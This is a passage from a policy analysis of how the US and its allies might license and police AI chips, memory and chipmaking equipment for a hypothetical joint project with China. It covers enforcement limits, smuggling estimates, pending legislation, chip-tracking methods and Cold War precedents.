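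Washington might be able to withstand the diplomatic damage from compelling the allies. South Korean firms have been subject to the American HBM rule since December 2024 without a public break between the two governments, and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica while it was fighting the MATCH Act. The allies also depend on the United States for their defence. But the HBM rule bound Micron as well as the Korean firms, and Pax Silica required very little of the Dutch, so neither case shows how an ally would respond if Washington held its firms to stricter controls than American firms faced. An ally seems more likely to refuse to help with the next control, or with the project itself if Washington wanted allied governments as sponsors, than to defy Washington openly.

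### What Washington could enforce alone

Washington could probably make ASML and Tokyo Electron obey. Both companies sell a limited number of large, expensive machines, know where most of those machines are, and need American parts and customers. The House texts would require Commerce to write to the chief executives of such companies, setting out their obligations and the penalties for violating them.

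Smaller suppliers are harder to control. A firm tempted to break the rule will compare the profit with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parts dealer can earn $2 million from a forbidden shipment. If American investigators working alone would catch 5 percent of such shipments, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter the dealer. If allied customs and licensing officers raise the chance to 25 percent, it has to exceed only $8 million.

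Allied customs officers enforce their own country's law. If the Netherlands allowed a sale that only American law forbade, a Dutch customs officer would have no reason to stop the shipment, and the Dutch licensing office might never see an application. American investigators would need Dutch help to obtain company records or question witnesses in the Netherlands. If the Dutch government considered the American rule illegitimate, it could give that help slowly, or not at all, without openly defying Washington.

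Servicing would be even harder to police, because much of it doesn't involve moving goods. An engineer in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, can talk a colleague in Shanghai through a repair. ASML would probably forbid this if Washington threatened its access to American parts, but the threat would matter less to independent firms and former employees.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is short of staff for its existing work. Witnesses at a House hearing in November 2025 complained of staff shortages and weak enforcement (Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025)). Kessler asked Congress for $303 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and requested a further increase of $215 million for 2027. He called his enforcement unit overburdened at a hearing in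 July 2026, according to Legis1. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. If the bureau cannot stop the smuggling of an American company's products, it would struggle to control Dutch and Japanese parts that the Dutch and Japanese governments did not want to restrict.

| Task | What Washington could do alone | What it would need from the ally |
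|---|---|---|
| Stop new sales of ASML scanners | Threaten penalties and withhold American parts | Little |
| Stop sales of smaller tools and spare parts | Penalise the firms it catches | Licence checks and customs inspections |
| Stop servicing | Put pressure on the manufacturer | Access to records and staff in the ally's territory |
| Detect false end users | Use its own intelligence | Exporters' applications and delivery records |

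Compulsion could also make the Dutch and Japanese controls less durable. If Washington took over the regulation of ASML's exports, a resentful Dutch government might let its own rules lapse and leave enforcement to the Americans. Scanner sales to China would then depend on American law alone, as HBM sales appear to now, and the next time Washington relaxed its rules, ASML would be free to sell as well. The MATCH Act gives the Netherlands a reason to keep its own controls, since it would regain control of its exports by matching the American ones. That incentive would be much weaker once Dutch ministers had seen Washington exempt American firms from the standard it was asking them to match.

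## Who would be licensed to supply the project, and who would object?

If Washington exempted a joint project from its controls, companies would still need export licences to supply it, and each licence names a seller. Governments would therefore decide which companies got the orders, sometimes choosing between their own company and an ally's.

### One application

Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 5,000 H200s to a project data centre in Shanghai. Under current American practice, the application would go through these steps:

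1. Nvidia applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security and states the quantity, the buyer, the end user and the purpose.
2. The bureau refers the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. A 1995 executive order gives it nine days to do so, and gives the departments 30 days to recommend approval or refusal.
3. If the departments disagree, the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which the Commerce Department chairs, takes up the case. A department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days in all, but the clock stops while officials inspect the buyer or seek assurances from a foreign government.
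4. The bureau issues the licence with conditions. For H200s, the exporter must certify that the buyer screens its own customers, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of the chip's American sales. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts that cap at nearly 900,000 chips, so 5,000 would be no problem.
5. Nvidia ships the chips through the United States, because the relaxed policy covers only exports from there, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
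6. China lets them in. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted", although Washington had licensed them, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. This should be easier for a project that Beijing sponsors.

The last appeal in step 3 goes to the president, so a president who had promised China the chips could overrule a reluctant department. The president could not overrule another government on goods that need its approval.

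| Goods for the project | American licence | Allied licence |
|---|---|---|
| H200s with Korean memory inside | Required | None |
| HBM shipped separately from South Korea | Required | None, under Korean law as of March 2025 |
| Immersion scanner from ASML's Dutch plant | Not required while the country exemption lasts | Dutch |
| Listed etching machine from Tokyo Electron's Japanese plant | Not required while the country exemption lasts | Japanese |

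A data centre could open with only American licences, but a chip plant would probably also need Dutch and Japanese ones. No published agreement obliges the Dutch or Japanese licensing offices to follow the American timetable.

### The permissions for Samsung and SK Hynix

For chipmaking equipment, the main precedent is the American permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to equip their memory plants in China. From 2023 to 2025, they had this permission under the validated end-user programme, which dates from 2007. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce reviews a foreign site and lists the goods it may receive. Suppliers can then ship those goods without a separate licence for each sale.

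Both companies had held validated end-user status for some goods before the 2022 controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) revised their lists of eligible goods on 17 October 2023. The revised permission had no end date, unlike the one-year authorisations of 2022.

On 29 August 2025 the bureau announced that it was withdrawing the status. The official notice appeared on 2 September and took effect on 31 December. It removed three companies from the list: Samsung's Chinese subsidiary, SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary, and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), whose plant SK Hynix had bought. Suppliers and the plants' own parent companies then needed licences for controlled goods, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

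The bureau gave no reason in the notice, but elsewhere it called the programme a "loophole", as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025) reported. It argued that the programme put American companies at a disadvantage, since no American-owned chip plant had the same privilege. It also said it would license what existing plants needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade.

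The bureau expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 more hours of paperwork, or about half an hour for each application. That estimate doesn't include the main burden on a factory, which is the wait for a machine or a spare part.

*South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) reported concern in Seoul about disrupted production. The South Korean industry ministry said it had told Washington that the plants' stable operation mattered to the world's chip supply. It also said it would keep negotiating to limit the harm. In September the Commerce Department proposed an annually reviewed "site license" to Korean officials, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025).

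Washington granted both companies an annual licence for 2026 just before the old status ended, according to two unnamed people cited in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. From 2027 they must reapply every year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). The 2026 licences expire at the end of this month. Washington does not publish individual licences, so their terms are less certain than the dates in the official notices.

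South Korea kept its plants supplied, but under a permission it has to renegotiate every year instead of a standing one. It also had little to bargain with in export controls, because the limits on its firms' HBM came from an American rule that Seoul could not relax. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have more leverage in a dispute over the project, since they issue licences that Washington might want.

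Washington would probably be less generous to a joint project than the precedent suggests, because the plants belong to companies from an allied country. It would have more reason to worry about a plant that the Chinese government partly controlled.

### What the suppliers and their governments would argue about

The first dispute would probably be over equal treatment of suppliers. If a project plant needed an etching machine, Lam Research would apply for a licence to the US Commerce Department, and Tokyo Electron would apply to Japan's trade ministry, METI. The two governments could apply different tests, and Lam could win the order simply because its licence came first. Lam would also have an advantage if American officials had consulted it while negotiating the project's equipment list with China.

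The Commerce Department would decide all the memory applications, judging Micron against its two Korean competitors. A fair rule would apply the same test and conditions to all three companies and decide competing applications on the same day. This would stop Micron from winning an order because it is American, though it would not guarantee SK Hynix one. Seoul could point out that the bureau itself cited equal treatment when it ended the Korean plants' status.

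Unequal rules can also favour an ally. After the Korean plants lost their status, suppliers needed an American licence to ship them American etching machines, but generally not Japanese ones. This gave Samsung a reason to order from Tokyo Electron instead of Lam Research. If American licensing for the project were slow, Lam could be the company that objects.

The governments would also disagree about how much equipment the project needed. Its Chinese participants would have a reason to ask for too much, since spare machines could serve other customers, and the suppliers would have little reason to object to a larger order, so someone else would have to check the figures. This is manageable for a data centre, where an engineer can estimate the number of chips from the size of the planned training runs. It is much harder for a factory, because machines break and production methods change. The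 operator of a plant on an annual licence has to predict which parts will fail over the coming year, or apply again when they do.

Allied officials might not accept an American estimate of the project's needs. For example, if a Dutch minister licensed two scanners when the project needed only one, the minister would have to justify the second to the Dutch parliament.

A government cannot cancel another government's licence, but it may be able to make that licence useless by refusing its own. A production line needs all its machines, so if the Dutch government refused to license a scanner, the plant could not run, even if Lam and Tokyo Electron already had licences to supply it. If the American, Dutch and Japanese governments each had a 90 percent chance of approving their part, and decided independently, the chance of all three approving would be 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

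A refusal would matter less if another company supplied the same kind of machine. If the Netherlands refused to license a deposition machine from the Dutch company ASM, the project might buy one from Lam instead. Washington could also use the foreign direct product rule to block a sale that the Dutch or Japanese government had approved.

At present, the company generally bears the cost of a refused sale. CSIS describes how Nvidia's H200 production stopped and started because the company could not tell how many chips the US and Chinese governments would let through. SK Hynix could probably resell a refused batch of HBM quickly while memory is scarce, but a machine built to the project's specifications would be harder to resell, and a refused servicing contract would bring in nothing.

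Allied companies might also ask for compensation for sales they still had to refuse to Chinese customers outside the project. Paying them from the project's budget would be awkward because China would be contributing to it, and Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to compensate ASML for obeying controls aimed at China.

### How the AI Overwatch Act would limit a president

The AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip measures that may become law with the annual defence bill, would restrict what a president could promise the project. It would bar exports of the most advanced chips and give Congress time to object to licences for weaker ones.

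The bar would last 18 months in the version added to the Senate's defence bill in July, according to Senator Jim Banks' office (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Faisal reported on 4 December that it would cover chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Other versions were stricter. A House committee approved a ban of at least two years in January (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win*, 2026), and an amendment offered in the House in June set no end date. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so the 18 months could still change. If the period began at the end of December 2026, it would run until the end of June 2028.

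The House amendment bars any chip with a "total processing performance" of 21,000 or more. This score is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

The amendment also bars any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more and first went on the market after 1 January 2026. This rule is meant to stop companies from designing chips to fall just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. It would also bar a new Nvidia chip with built-in protection against use outside the joint project, even if the chip was slower than an H200. The amendment contains no presidential waiver.

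The Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees the application and proposed licence for H200-class chips at least 30 days before approving the licence. The wait would be 60 days for submissions made between 10 July and 7 September. Congress could use the time to pass a joint resolution against the sale.

A president who wanted the project would presumably veto such a resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. Khawam notes that the bill copies the procedure for arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions since the 1970s without blocking any sale. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, required the 30-day wait but did not mention a resolution. The difference between the Senate bill and the House amendment is small, because Congress can pass a law against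 a sale anyway and the House amendment has no fast track for the vote.

Congress has more influence over arms sales through an informal practice. The State Department shows committees a proposed sale before the official notice, and generally does not proceed if a committee's chair or senior opposition member places a hold on it. If the Commerce Department adopted the same practice for chips, one of these members could delay a project licence for much longer than 30 days.

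The certifications might be a bigger obstacle than the vote. Under the House amendment, Commerce would have to certify that the end user "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. Commerce would find it difficult to certify that honestly for a project the Chinese government co-sponsors. It would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce American buyers' supply of AI chips or components such as high-bandwidth memory. A shortage of Korean memory in the United States could therefore count against a licence for the project.

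The amendment appears to cover HBM sold separately too, because the American control list puts it in the same category as AI chips. SK Hynix might then have to wait 30 days for each licence and have its customer and quantities disclosed to Congress. The act would not apply to chipmaking equipment.

A president would keep some discretion. The amendment would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, but the administration would decide when to send it. The licence requirement also applies only to recipients located in China or another country of concern, or with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. A Swiss-run data centre in Switzerland would fall outside it, although Faisal reports that the negotiated bill also targets Chinese AI firms' remote use of overseas chips.

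### A standing rule or separate licences?

Washington could give the project a standing permission like the one the Korean plants used to have, an annual licence like the one they have now, or a separate licence for each order.

| | Speed | Predictability | Room for lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | Fast once granted | Good until Washington withdraws it | Mostly while officials write the rule |
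| Annual licence | Fast for listed goods, slow for anything unforeseen | Good for a year | At every renewal |
| Separate licences | Slow | Poor | At every order |

Separate licences would probably be fast enough for a data centre. The project could order all its chips in one or two batches, and a 30-day wait matters little when construction takes a year or more. Separate licences would be a serious burden for a chip plant, where one late part can stop a production line. The bureau's estimate of 1,000 extra applications a year for three Korean-owned companies comes to more than 300 for each.

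A standing permission can be withdrawn quickly. The Korean companies had one with no end date and lost it on about four months' notice. There was no public consultation, because changes to American export control rules don't require one. But a standing permission would help the allies, because a published rule would let Tokyo and Seoul see whether their firms could supply the project on the same terms as American ones. With confidential licences, SK Hynix might learn that Micron's had better conditions only after Micron had won the order.

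Separate licences also give companies more chances to lobby. Nvidia can lobby Washington whenever an application is pending, which a smaller Japanese supplier cannot do. CSIS's article argues that officials should not use export controls to direct companies' production and sales. Officials would find that hard to avoid if they had to pick a supplier for every order.

The AI Overwatch Act would prohibit general licences for the AI chips it covers. An annual licence for a named site and a fixed number of chips would probably still be legal, and Congress would then review the project's chips once a year instead of order by order. Chipmaking equipment could still receive a standing permission under that act, but the Senate version of the MATCH Act would require a policy of denial for such equipment.

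Annual licences would also give Washington leverage over the allies. If SK Hynix's permission to supply the project came up for renewal every December, alongside the licences for its Chinese plants, American officials could use both renewals to press Seoul on other matters, such as adopting a Korean export control on HBM.

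## How would exempted goods help Chinese users outside the project?

A licence for the joint project would name the goods, the site and perhaps the permitted users. Other people and companies in China could still benefit from those goods through diversion, shared use or displacement.

Diversion breaches the licence. For example, an employee might take AI chips out of the project's data centre in Shanghai and sell them to a military contractor.

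In shared use, outsiders use the goods without moving them. The contractor might log in to the data centre, or a project factory might make processors for Huawei between project orders. A licence that limits who may use the goods would forbid this, but a licence that specifies only the site might not.

Displacement does not breach a licence, because no outsider uses the imported goods. For example, a laboratory that moves its training to the project's Nvidia chips can lend the contractor its old Huawei chips, which the licence does not cover.

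### Why displacement could outweigh diversion

Suppose, with invented figures, that the project imports 100,000 H200s and that 2 percent of them go astray. Outsiders gain 2,000 chips.

Suppose also that an H200 does the work of 2.5 Chinese chips, and that Chinese participants use 40,000 of the H200s for work they would otherwise have done on their own chips. This frees 100,000 Chinese chips, which together match 40,000 H200s, or 20 times the 2,000 that outsiders gained through diversion. Better guards at the data centre could at most prevent the diversion.

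The 100,000 figure is an upper limit for this example. If the participants would not have done the work without the project, moving it there frees no chips. Some freed chips might also sit idle for lack of electricity or engineers.

Imported chips seem unlikely to make Chinese companies buy fewer chips from Huawei. If they did, Huawei might make fewer, and displacement would also be smaller. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term without changing China's push to make its own chips. The study predates Nvidia's halt in deliveries, but Beijing's rationing of H200s is consistent with that conclusion.

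We can safely assume that Chinese chips are weaker than H200s, though the exact ratio is uncertain. Feith writes that Huawei's latest chip still lags the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 and has about the same processing speed as an H200. The ratio doesn't change the total computing power outsiders gain. If Chinese chips were weaker than assumed, 40,000 H200s would free more of them, and the freed chips would still match the H200s in total computing power.

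The effect depends on how many chips are imported. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. At the example's ratio, those would take over the work of a million Chinese chips, more than Huawei was thought to have made in 2025. A project that bought 5,000 H200s would free at most 5,000 Chinese chips at that ratio.

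### How many AI chips reach China illegally?

There has never been a licensed project like this in China, so no one has measured how often chips go missing from one. The closest evidence is on smuggling.

The latest thorough estimate, in the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

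Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates:

1. It added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The result was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
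2. It multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use those sellers. This gave about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The first estimate depends heavily on a guess about what share of diverted chips investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI assumed about 25 percent, with a possible range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the chips in its list of allegations. One concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that seems to have imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres hold. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

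Other estimates are similar but not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. As part of their research, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI used parts of their method, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from their figure to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

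Customs records provide separate evidence on smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain a gap of that size, but customs records also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

Prosecutors have brought several large cases this year:

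- In March, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion of servers. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China.
- In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).
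- On 1 October, American agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million of servers, as announced in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

These are charges, and courts may reject some of them. They do make it hard to doubt that smuggling on a large scale exists.

Some chips also reached Chinese users without being smuggled into China. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a gap in the American rules that allowed shipments to Chinese companies' units abroad for about a year. One industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) cites a CBS investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in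 the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Leasing is closer to shared use than to diversion. Epoch AI's total excludes chips that stay outside China.

A joint project would differ from these cases in ways that make diversion both harder and easier. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert it. Nvidia could ship the project's chips straight to a known address. Once the chips were in China, though, a thief would easily find buyers, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts.

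The project might reduce smuggling a little, because a laboratory with legal access to H200s has less reason to pay a smuggler's markup. Epoch AI notes that black-market demand seemed to fall when the US first lifted its H20 restrictions.

On this evidence, a 2 percent loss is a reasonable illustration but shouldn't be used as a forecast. Even if that loss occurred, the 2,000 lost H200s would add only 0.3 percent to what smugglers had probably already delivered.

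### Memory and chipmaking equipment

A chip that is training one model can't train another at the same time, so the project would lose any computing time that an outsider used. The project's managers would therefore have their own reason to notice outside use.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is similar once a factory has packaged it beside a processor. Before that, a stack can go into any compatible processor, and Chinese users outside the project would want it badly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. If a processor needs eight stacks, 8,000 stolen stacks would let Huawei finish another 1,000 processors. Packaging plants ruin some stacks in normal production, so inspectors would find it hard to tell theft from waste.

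Memory can also cause displacement. If the project's processors use Korean HBM, Chinese memory makers can supply other customers with the stacks that would have gone to the project.

Chipmaking equipment poses a larger problem because a machine keeps producing. The best evidence on how much it produces comes from a study of the immersion DUV machines that Chinese plants already own, *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion sales. Fedasiuk and Torres infer that China received about 90 machines, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

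They then estimate how much those machines could make. A typical one prints at least 275 wafers an hour, so it could complete about 2.4 million passes a year if it never stopped. A 7-nanometre processor needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers are so fine that an immersion machine must print them two to four times. After accounting for these steps and repeats, they conclude that the 90 machines could support several million wafers a year.

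That is a rough estimate of what the machines could do, and their owners probably use many of them to make older chips. It also leaves out memory and packaging, which Fedasiuk and Torres list as separate bottlenecks. They put China's current capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of the American-led industry's, but they are confident that China's existing machines can print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026.

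Their figures help to show how much one exempted machine could produce for outsiders. Suppose an immersion scanner in a project factory runs at half its maximum, or 1.2 million passes a year, and prints only the 12 finest layers of each wafer, with four passes per layer. It could then process 25,000 wafers a year. If the project needs 20,000 of them and each remaining wafer yields ten good processors, outsiders could get 50,000 processors a year. Over ten years they would get 500,000, compared with the 2,000 chips that went missing from the data centre. The shares and yields are invented, and the factory would also need spare capacity on all its other machines. But even if the yield were a tenth as high, outsiders would get many more processors than the data centre lost.

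CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) reports that servicing by ASML can extend a chipmaking machine's life to as much as 30 years. Citing an unnamed industry expert, it says the machines need ASML's attention about every six months, and it argues that a year without servicing would significantly degrade China's stock of them. If so, an exemption for spare parts and servicing alone could help Chinese users outside the project for as long as the project factory also worked for them.

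According to the same analysis, older machines are easy to buy because the controls keep the most advanced immersion machines from everyone in China but keep the less advanced ones only from particular companies. Most Chinese companies can therefore buy the less advanced ones legally. An exemption for a project factory would add another permitted buyer, whose machines might be better than the ones those companies can buy.

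State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the five big toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. This suggests that separating a project factory from the rest of the Chinese industry would be difficult, because the state could own both the factory and the companies that wanted its spare capacity. The figure is not evidence of diversion, because the committee did not look for illegal sales.

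No source cited here documents a factory that received an exemption for one purpose and secretly served another. The concern is based on what the machines can do and who would control them. This evidence is weaker than the smuggling cases are for chips, but the possible loss is greater.

| Goods | Diversion | Shared use | Displacement | How long outsiders benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Small and easy to resell | Possible by remote login, but the project loses the time | Frees Chinese chips | A few years |
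| HBM | Easy before packaging, hard afterwards | Not possible | Frees Chinese-made memory | The life of one processor |
| Equipment | Hard for large machines, easier for parts | Easy if the factory has spare capacity | Frees machines in other Chinese plants | Ten years or more |

### What inspections and tracking could detect

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may attach to this year's defence bill, is meant to detect diverted chips. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

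The bill would accept methods other than a device inside the chip. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, location checks by electronic signal, and anything else the department approves.

The industry disagrees about whether electronic checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

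In an electronic check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip, which must reply at once, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. The chip cannot appear closer than it is, because no signal can travel faster than light.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from September 2026, found timed signals the most practical way to track chips at scale. CSET assessed five kinds of method and judged only timed signals and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Across more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals did. CSET still warned that tracking has significant shortcomings and recommended inspections to follow up its leads.

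For a joint project, the ranking might reverse, with inspections more useful than location checks. Smuggling investigators need to know whether a chip that should be in Malaysia has gone to China. The project's chips would already be in China, and a check accurate to 200 kilometres could not distinguish the project's data centre from another building in Shanghai. A server inside the data centre could make the check more precise, but delays in the equipment would still limit its accuracy, and someone would have to guard the server. Inspectors, however, would have only one address to visit.

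Inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 2,000 of 100,000 chips were missing, picking 150 serial numbers at random would give them a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one missing chip (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). This works only if the operator cannot choose the sample or substitute other hardware. The Super Micro case included an allegation about fake equipment, so inspectors would need to make each chip identify itself electronically. Rehman, who admits to having no legal expertise, sensibly points out that the bill asks for "periodic" audits when inspections should be unannounced.

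Knowing a chip's location does little to prevent shared use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. In June, the Republican congressman Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment under which the department would also look for ways to tell whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed". Access would include remote use, but the amendment calls for an assessment without specifying a method.

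Data centres' billing and usage records could expose shared use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware and notes that these records already exist and show who used how many chips for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. But the data centres in those tests were cooperating, and no one has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to mislead it. The software also would not show who the training was for.

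Ansari also considers meters built into the chip that count its calculations. These would be harder to falsify than the operator's own records. But they need another 18 months to four years of development and a further four years to become widespread, so a project that started in 2027 could not rely on them.

In a factory, inspectors would compare the wafers that went in with the processors the project received. They would need a resident team and access to production records, because a factory can switch between customers within a day. The House committee recommends location tracking for chipmaking equipment, which would help if someone moved a machine but wouldn't detect a scanner that stayed in place and was used to make Huawei's processors.

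None of these methods can detect displacement, because the evidence would be in other data centres, on chips the licence does not cover. To detect it, American officials would have to know what Chinese companies were doing with all their chips before and after the project began. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power without better information about the total. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, far more than the 40,000 displaced in the example.

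| Method | Diversion | Shared use | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspections | Yes, if inspectors can identify each chip or machine | Only with access to usage or production records | No |
| Timed signals to chips | Yes over long distances, poorly within one city | No | No |
| Customer checks and usage records | No | Yes, if the records are honest | No |
| Factory production records | Missing wafers and processors | Yes, if the records are honest | No |
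| Location tracking on machines | Yes | No | No |

The Chip Security Act would therefore mainly address the least damaging of the three routes. It might still be worth having for the project's sake, because even a small theft could do serious political harm if it became public.

### How one ally's leak affects the others

A leak weakens an ally's reason to keep its own export control, because the control then denies China a smaller share of its supply. Suppose a project factory starts using Dutch scanners to make processors for Huawei. Japan still refuses to equip Huawei's own plants, but Huawei now gets some of its processors anyway, so Japan gives up the same sales for a smaller benefit.

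Under the earlier condition for keeping a control, this could spread from one ally to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Japan and the Netherlands each value a complete denial at 8, and that restraint costs Japan 6 and the Netherlands 5. At first the controls deny China 80 percent of what it wants, which is worth 6.4 to each ally, so both keep them. The leak reduces the share to 70 percent, worth 5.6, and Japan drops its control. With Japanese machines on sale, the share falls to 55 percent, worth 4.4, and the Netherlands drops its control too, although the leak alone would not have changed its decision.

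A small leak matters only when an ally is already close to its limit. Losing 2,000 chips from a data centre would barely change the share, but a factory with spare capacity might change it noticeably.

Allies' beliefs about a leak could matter as much as its size. In June, the American commerce secretary and ASML, which makes EUV machines, disagreed about whether one had reached China, which ASML denied. If Washington alone inspected the project, Japan would have to take its word that Dutch or American goods had stayed in place. A Japanese official who suspected a leak could not prove it or rule it out, and Tokyo Electron would be asking why it should keep refusing orders.

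CNAS acknowledges that allied toolmakers lose sales under the controls, while American chip and AI companies gain from weaker Chinese competition. An ally whose companies bear much of this cost would probably be less patient with a leak from an exemption that Washington negotiated.

The record since 2022 gives some reason to doubt that controls would collapse one after another. When allied toolmakers sold to Chinese companies that American firms had to refuse (backfilling), the United States kept its own controls, and its legislators demanded that the allies tighten theirs. But the United States seems to value the controls more than its allies do, and it can threaten Japan and the Netherlands in ways they cannot threaten it. If Chinese users outside the project obtained goods through an American exemption, the allies could not respond with their own version of the MATCH Act. They could complain,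 or they could license more of their own sales, which would be hard for outsiders to see.

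## What happened when earlier control regimes made exceptions?

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted trade with communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which also approved thousands of exceptions to its own lists of restricted goods. Like today's chip controls, CoCom was not based on a treaty, each member enforced the rules through its own law, and the United States wanted stricter rules than most other members did. Unlike today's allies, CoCom's members agreed on shared lists and met every week in Paris, where any member could object to a sale.

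### Britain's break over China in 1957

During the Korean War, the members began restricting trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. They kept these extra restrictions, known as the China differential, after the fighting ended in 1953. The gap widened in August 1954, when they relaxed the rules for the Soviet bloc but not for China. Britain, France, Japan and West Germany wanted to sell more to China and pressed for a change.

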